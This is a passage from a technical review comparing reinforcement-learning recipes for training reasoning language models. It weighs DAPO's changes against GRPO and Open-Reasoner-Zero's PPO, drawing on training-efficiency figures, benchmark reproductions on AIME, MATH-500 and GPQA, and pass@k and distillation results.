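**Clip-higher** slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy on their aligned models. On base models it barely changed entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. This seems to conflict with DAPO, which starts from a base model. One likely reason is that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in their base-model runs. Their training batch was the same size as a whole rollout, so each rollout appears to have fed one update, compared with 16 in DAPO. But their aligned models benefited under the same settings, so the number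 of updates can't be the whole explanation.

They also looked at which tokens were clipped. With an upper limit of 0.2, these were often words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new line of reasoning. At 0.28, they were more often common function words such as "is" and "the". This supports the idea that clipping at 0.2 restricts exploration.

Newer methods do better than clip-higher. PPO-style clipping removes a token from the update when it passes the limit, while CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the token's weight but keeps it in the update. Khatri and colleagues estimated a substantially higher accuracy ceiling for CISPO than for DAPO's loss. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), a 30B Qwen3 base model averaged 47.4% on three years of AIME problems when trained with CISPO and 39.5% when trained with GRPO and clip-higher. Neither result shows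 that clip-higher is worse than ordinary clipping.

**Dynamic sampling** has produced the most mixed results. In *VL Norm* (2025), it raised a 3B model's average accuracy on Countdown from 0.847 to 0.913. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5B model averaged 71.2% on four mathematics benchmarks without it and 70.6% with it. *What Broke & Why* nevertheless recommends it as the one DAPO idea to adopt for mathematics.

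Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5B instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and found no benefit from dynamic sampling. Accuracy with dynamic sampling peaked near step 75 and then fell behind the run without it, and each step took over 25% longer. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, DAPO without dynamic sampling scored 53.3% and GRPO scored 50.8%. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove a prompt's correct responses, leaving only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's published method removes only whole groups, so either this explanation is wrong or Lian tested a different procedure.

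Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) object to filtering on theoretical grounds in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They calculate that, for a problem the policy solves 10% of the time, with 16 responses per group, filtering multiplies the average negative advantage of a wrong response by 1.26 but hardly changes the average advantage of a correct one. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid its observed errors instead of building on its rare successes.

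The calculation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The average penalty grows only because filtering removes the all-wrong groups, whose advantages were all zero. The advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero, as they did without filtering.

Gan and colleagues' experiments do support DAPO as a package. After 200 steps with a 4,000-token limit, it beat GRPO on AIME 2024 by 19.0% to 15.3% with a 4B base model and by 24.6% to 18.5% with an 8B one. Doubling the advantage of correct responses to hard problems raised DAPO's scores further, to 24.0% and 30.5%. They did not test this adjustment without dynamic sampling, so these gains do not show that dynamic sampling was at fault.

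**Token-level loss** is better supported for base models than for aligned ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it helped their 8B base model learn faster and reach a higher peak accuracy, whereas GRPO's averaging usually worked better for the aligned version. In *VIMPO* (2026), it also improved GRPO's average score with a 4B base model. In *DCPO* (2025), however, averaging within each response did better than the baselines with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

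The effects of **overlong filtering and the overlong penalty** depend on the length limit and the starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that filtering helped clearly with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000, because most of the responses cut off at the higher limit were repetitive or would never have finished. DAPO's limit is 20,480, so this finding fits the DAPO team's decision to drop filtering better than it fits the 6-point gain in their paper. In *VL Norm*, neither filtering nor the penalty helped on Countdown. In *JustRL* (2025), adding the penalty when training a 1.5B DeepSeek model lowered its AIME 2024 plateau from 55% to 50%, and entropy fell from 1.2–1.4 to 0.5–0.6.

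Liu, Liu and colleagues also built a simpler recipe without a critic, which keeps token-level loss and drops DAPO's other three changes. It subtracts each group's average reward, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On their 4B and 8B base models, this recipe did better than both GRPO and full DAPO. Their runs used at most 5,000 training problems and mostly an 8,000-token limit, so they do not show that the simpler recipe would reach 50% with Qwen2.5-32B.

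## Where the two disagree and what the evidence shows

### Which run took less training?

Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero used a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, and that DAPO used roughly five times as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero. DeepSeek's run lasted over 10,000 steps and Open-Reasoner-Zero's lasted 1,200, so the first ratio may be closer to an eighth. The DAPO team claims to have used half as many steps as DeepSeek. *DAPO* gives no exact count in its text, but half of DeepSeek's total is about 5,000, which roughly fits the fivefold figure.

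All three teams count policy updates, as *DeepSeek-R1* confirms for its own steps in the caption to R1-Zero's curves. The updates differ greatly in size, however:

| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek's Qwen run | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | 1,200 | over 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Responses per update | 8,192 | 512 | 512 |
| Rollouts | 1,200 | about 625 | about 310 |
| Responses used in updates | 9.8 million | 5.1 million | 2.6 million |

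Counted in responses, the ranking reverses. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on nearly twice as many as DeepSeek and almost four times as many as DAPO.

DAPO's total leaves out the responses that dynamic sampling discards. If the run used the example configuration in verl's documentation, it generated at least 24,576 responses per rollout, or 7.7 million overall. That is more than DeepSeek's total but less than Open-Reasoner-Zero's. DAPO's total could exceed Open-Reasoner-Zero's too if the program often needed a second batch of prompts to find 512 with both correct and incorrect responses.

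The number of responses is only a rough measure of computation, because their lengths vary. Open-Reasoner-Zero also trained a critic as large as the policy, updating it 12 times per rollout, or 14,400 times in all. GPU-hours would be a fairer measure, but DeepSeek's cost table, which lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, has no entry for the Qwen run. With fewer and larger updates, a team with enough GPUs can generate the responses in parallel and may finish sooner, but the low step count is not evidence that Open-Reasoner-Zero used less computation.

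Open-Reasoner-Zero also repeated its problems much less than DAPO did. Its main stage drew 140,800 prompts, about one pass over its 129,000 problems, with 64 attempts at each. DAPO's updates covered about 160,000 prompts, or more than nine passes over its 17,000 problems. DAPO reached a similar AIME score with this smaller set, which weakens Hu and colleagues' claim that a very large training set is essential. They compared 57,000 problems with the 7,500 in MATH, which are also easier than most competition problems.

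### Which finished model is better?

Hu and colleagues tested DAPO's released model alongside their own. A separate group, with members from Tsinghua and the video company Kuaishou, also tested both models (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*). Its benchmarks included HMMT, another high-school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Open-Reasoner-Zero, StepFun's test | DAPO, StepFun's test | Open-Reasoner-Zero, outside test | DAPO, outside test | Qwen2.5-32B base, outside test |
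|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.0 | 37.9 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 8.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | – | – | 20.9 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5 | 16.0 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 34.9 |

The models are too close to rank on AIME. In StepFun's test, DAPO led by 1.9 points on AIME 2025, which is about 9 more correct answers out of 480 if the team sampled 16 answers per problem, as it did for its curves. Random sampling alone can give such a difference a standard error of up to 3.2 points. More samples would reduce this noise but would not show how the models compare on a different set of 30 problems.

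The outside test illustrates the second problem. DAPO led by 8.7 points on AIME 2024, too much for sampling to explain, but it had no lead on AIME 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero also scored 6 points lower on AIME 2024 than in its own team's test, and different test settings are a likely reason.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such settings affect scores, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, by up to 8. One model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across computing clusters. Hu, Lu and colleagues set top-p to 0.95, whereas the DAPO team used 0.7 in its own evaluation.

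Hochlehnert and colleagues also report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs with different random seeds. The upper figure is probably a full range rather than a standard deviation, because independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1. Their advice to average at least 10 runs is sound in either case, and both reproductions averaged more than 10. They found that many published gains from reinforcement learning shrank or vanished on retesting, but named Open-Reasoner-Zero as a consistent exception.

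### The integer-answer habit

Outside AIME, Open-Reasoner-Zero scores higher, on some benchmarks by a wide margin. Hu and colleagues noticed that DAPO's model tends to answer with an integer even on multiple-choice questions with no integer options. They suspected that this came from its training data, in which every answer is an integer. A correct fraction would have received the same penalty as a wrong answer in training.

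Hu, Lu and colleagues found the same tendency to give integer answers. One MATH-500 problem asks for p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5 and p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2, 3, …, 7. DAPO's model worked out the correct value, 3/56, and then gave an integer as its final answer. Across MATH-500 it scored slightly below the base model, although it had tripled the base model's score on AIME 2024. A learned answer format fits this pattern much better than a loss of mathematical ability does. The same tendency may account for part of the gap on HMMT, where answers are often fractions or roots.

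The two tests give very different GPQA scores for DAPO. StepFun's score, 16.0, is below the 25 expected from random guessing, which suggests that many answers were not valid options. The outside test used the prompt from DAPO's own paper and gave 48.7, well above the base model. DAPO's training evidently improved its science reasoning, and StepFun's figure mostly reflects a mismatch between the model's answer format and the test. Open-Reasoner-Zero still leads by 9 points.

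StepFun's results on broader knowledge tests are also mixed. DAPO's model scored 79.7 on MMLU, below the base model's 83.3, but 64.5 on the harder MMLU-Pro, above the base model's 55.1. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher than both models on each test, with 84.9 on MMLU and 74.4 on MMLU-Pro.

Open-Reasoner-Zero is the better model for general use. This does not show that PPO is the better algorithm, because the two teams trained on different data, and the largest gap, on MATH-500, comes mainly from how DAPO's team prepared the answers in its training data. Either algorithm could be trained on problems with varied answer formats or on integers alone.

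### Does plain PPO make DAPO's changes unnecessary?

Open-Reasoner-Zero matched DAPO on AIME without adopting its four changes as such. The reasons differ from change to change.

**Clip-higher** would make no difference in Open-Reasoner-Zero, where clipping never takes effect because every policy update uses newly generated responses. In DAPO, clipping can affect 15 of the 16 updates on each rollout. Clip-higher therefore corrects a side effect of reusing old responses.

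DeepSeek may have avoided it in another way. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clipping range of ε = 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero. At that setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.11 before clipping applied, compared with 0.012 at the usual ε = 0.2. The lower limit on the probability ratio would be −9, which has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. DeepSeek says that a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high ε can make training unstable.

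The paper does not give ε for the Qwen run. If DeepSeek used a similar value there, DAPO's plain GRPO baseline clipped much more tightly than the algorithm that produced DeepSeek's 47.0. That difference would explain much of the baseline's low score and support the DAPO team's suspicion that the January paper had left out something important.

Dynamic sampling addresses a weakness of GRPO that a critic removes. When all the responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO gives every response an advantage of 0. PPO with λ = 1 gives each token an advantage of +0.1 before normalization if its critic predicted a reward of 0.9. This advantage shrinks as the critic becomes more accurate, so very easy prompts still waste computation, but they provide some training signal.

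Open-Reasoner-Zero's larger groups would also have reduced the problem under GRPO. When the policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all the responses are correct in 44% of 16-response groups and about 4% of 64-response groups.

The two papers agree on **token-level loss**. Open-Reasoner-Zero's published objective sums the terms for all tokens without dividing by response length, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. Its success is therefore not evidence against DAPO's token-level loss.

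Open-Reasoner-Zero's simpler method has no **overlong penalty**, which may have hurt its model. On the same polynomial problem, the model broke off mid-sentence, closed its reasoning and guessed a wrong answer. The response was close to the maximum length used in training but well within the test's limit. Hu, Lu and colleagues suggest that such last-minute guesses had sometimes been right in training and earned a reward. They say they often saw this behaviour in models trained this way.

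StepFun compared PPO with plain GRPO, not with DAPO, so its results do not settle the disagreement. If the GRPO run also made one update per rollout, clipping played no part in its collapse, and clip-higher could not have prevented it. The cause would have to be something else, such as how GRPO scales advantages or weights long responses. Neither team ran the experiment that would decide the question, which is a test of Open-Reasoner-Zero's version of PPO against full DAPO on the same data and with the same batch size.

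### A higher ceiling or a faster climb?

A recipe can look better at the end of a run because it learns faster or because it can reach a higher level. To separate the two, Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to each of their training runs:

$$
R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}
$$

Here C is the compute spent, in GPU-hours, R_C is the accuracy on held-out problems after that much compute, and R₀ is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling, the accuracy that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between two recipes is weak evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

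Khatri and colleagues' results for batch size show why short runs can mislead. With a batch size of 768, the ceiling was 0.610 and half the gain took about 2,500 GPU-hours, while with 2,048 the ceiling was 0.645 and half the gain took about 10,900. According to the fitted curves, the smaller batch has made 97% of its possible gain after 16,000 GPU-hours and the larger batch only 66%, so a comparison at that point would probably favour the recipe with the lower ceiling. Open-Reasoner-Zero's very large batches may also slow progress toward a higher ceiling, although Khatri and colleagues did not test batches of that size.

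They also found that loosening the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss raises the ceiling up to a point, then lowers it. This supports the DAPO team's decision to treat clipping as important.

Other effects depended on the surrounding recipe. CISPO raised the ceiling in a basic setup, but in the full recipe, ScaleRL, switching back to DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same and only slowed learning (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77). Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic setup but also made little difference in the full recipe.

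Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit. Runs with the smaller batch tended to break down once 10–15% of responses were cut off. This resembles the collapse in StepFun's GRPO run.

These experiments bear only indirectly on the dispute. Khatri and colleagues started from an 8B model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and their comparison of established recipes did not include PPO with a critic. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues this research, focusing on compute used for sampling. Neither reproduction published enough long runs to estimate a ceiling. Open-Reasoner-Zero's score rose by about 7 points in its last 100 steps, on a harder selection of problems, so its main run had not reached the limit of what the model could learn.

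### What the rising curves measure

Part of the rise in DAPO's accuracy curve probably comes from the model learning to follow the prompt. The curve starts near 0%, but Hu, Lu and colleagues got 16.8% from the same base model on AIME 2024 without a prompt template. The gain in problem-solving is therefore closer to 34 points than to 50.

Another question is whether training teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. With n sampled answers, c of them correct, the usual estimate for one problem is

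$$
\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}
$$

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, pass@8 | AIME 2025, one answer | AIME 2025, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 16.8 | 46.9 | 8.3 | 27.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.9 | 65.9 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| DAPO | 50.6 | 71.3 | 32.9 | 51.7 |

These results from Hu, Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement is in reliability, since the base model does about as well on AIME 2024 with eight attempts as the trained models do with one. But the trained models do much better than the base model when both get eight attempts, so they also solve some problems that the base model rarely gets right.

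Eight attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve those problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and a 99% chance in 256.

On AIME 2024, responses averaged about 1,100 tokens for the base model, 7,900 for DAPO and 10,200 for Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Hu, Lu and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" remained rare in DAPO's responses, and they saw similar patterns in the other models trained this way. They also had GPT-4o count the passages in which a model tried a different approach or questioned its own reasoning, and found no large increase over the base model. Both methods depend on wording and could miss silent or formal checking. Still, the results suggest that the two projects reproduced R1-Zero's length curve more fully than the change in style DeepSeek described.

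### Could the base model have seen the answers?

AIME 2024 took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the base model may have seen the problems in its training text. AIME 2025 took place after the release, which makes it a cleaner test. Both models rose from the base model's 8.3% to about 33% on AIME 2025, so memorized AIME 2024 answers cannot explain most of what they learned.

Scores fall from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw large drops in many models trained with reinforcement learning and read them as a sign of overfitting to AIME 2024. In the outside test, DAPO's score fell by 18 points and Open-Reasoner-Zero's by 9. In StepFun's test, the drops were 10 and 12 points respectively, so there is no consistent evidence that one recipe overfitted more. The base model's score also fell by half, which could mean that the 2025 problems were harder or that its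 training data included some of the 2024 ones.

Reinforcement learning may only be bringing out long reasoning that recent base models already learned from text written by other AI systems. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Large gains therefore don't require exposure to such text, though it may still have helped Qwen2.5-32B.

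Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that conclusions about reinforcement learning drawn from some Qwen models do not carry over to other model families. This caution applies to both reproductions because their main results come from Qwen2.5 models.

### The comparison with distillation

Hu, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on just 920 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. They kept the solutions with wrong answers, about 15% of the total. The resulting model scored 61.2 on AIME 2024, 50.0 on AIME 2025 and 60.0 on GPQA Diamond, ahead of both reproductions on all three. Its pass@8 on AIME 2024 was 82.7, so it also solved a wider range of problems.

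The small number of examples doesn't reflect the compute needed to train R1 first, which DeepSeek puts at 147,000 GPU-hours, including R1-Zero and the preparation of fine-tuning data. Distillation takes less compute for a team that has access to a strong teacher, but it cannot show how a model learns to reason without one, which is what the two reproductions were designed to study.

The teacher's strength also affects the result. Javaheri and colleagues used a 14B Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher for most of their models, and used the same questions for both methods. In almost every case, reinforcement learning improved single-answer accuracy more than distillation, while distillation improved pass@k more at high k. They could test the combination only on the smaller models, where distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy.

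StepFun's results support combining distillation with reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues applied their recipe to a 14B Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, using the 13,000 hard problems from the last stage of their 32B run. After 300 steps, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.2 on AIME 2024 and from 49.1 to 60.0 on AIME 2025. This 14B model scored 27 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model on AIME 2024, so the starting model mattered far more than any gap between PPO and DAPO.
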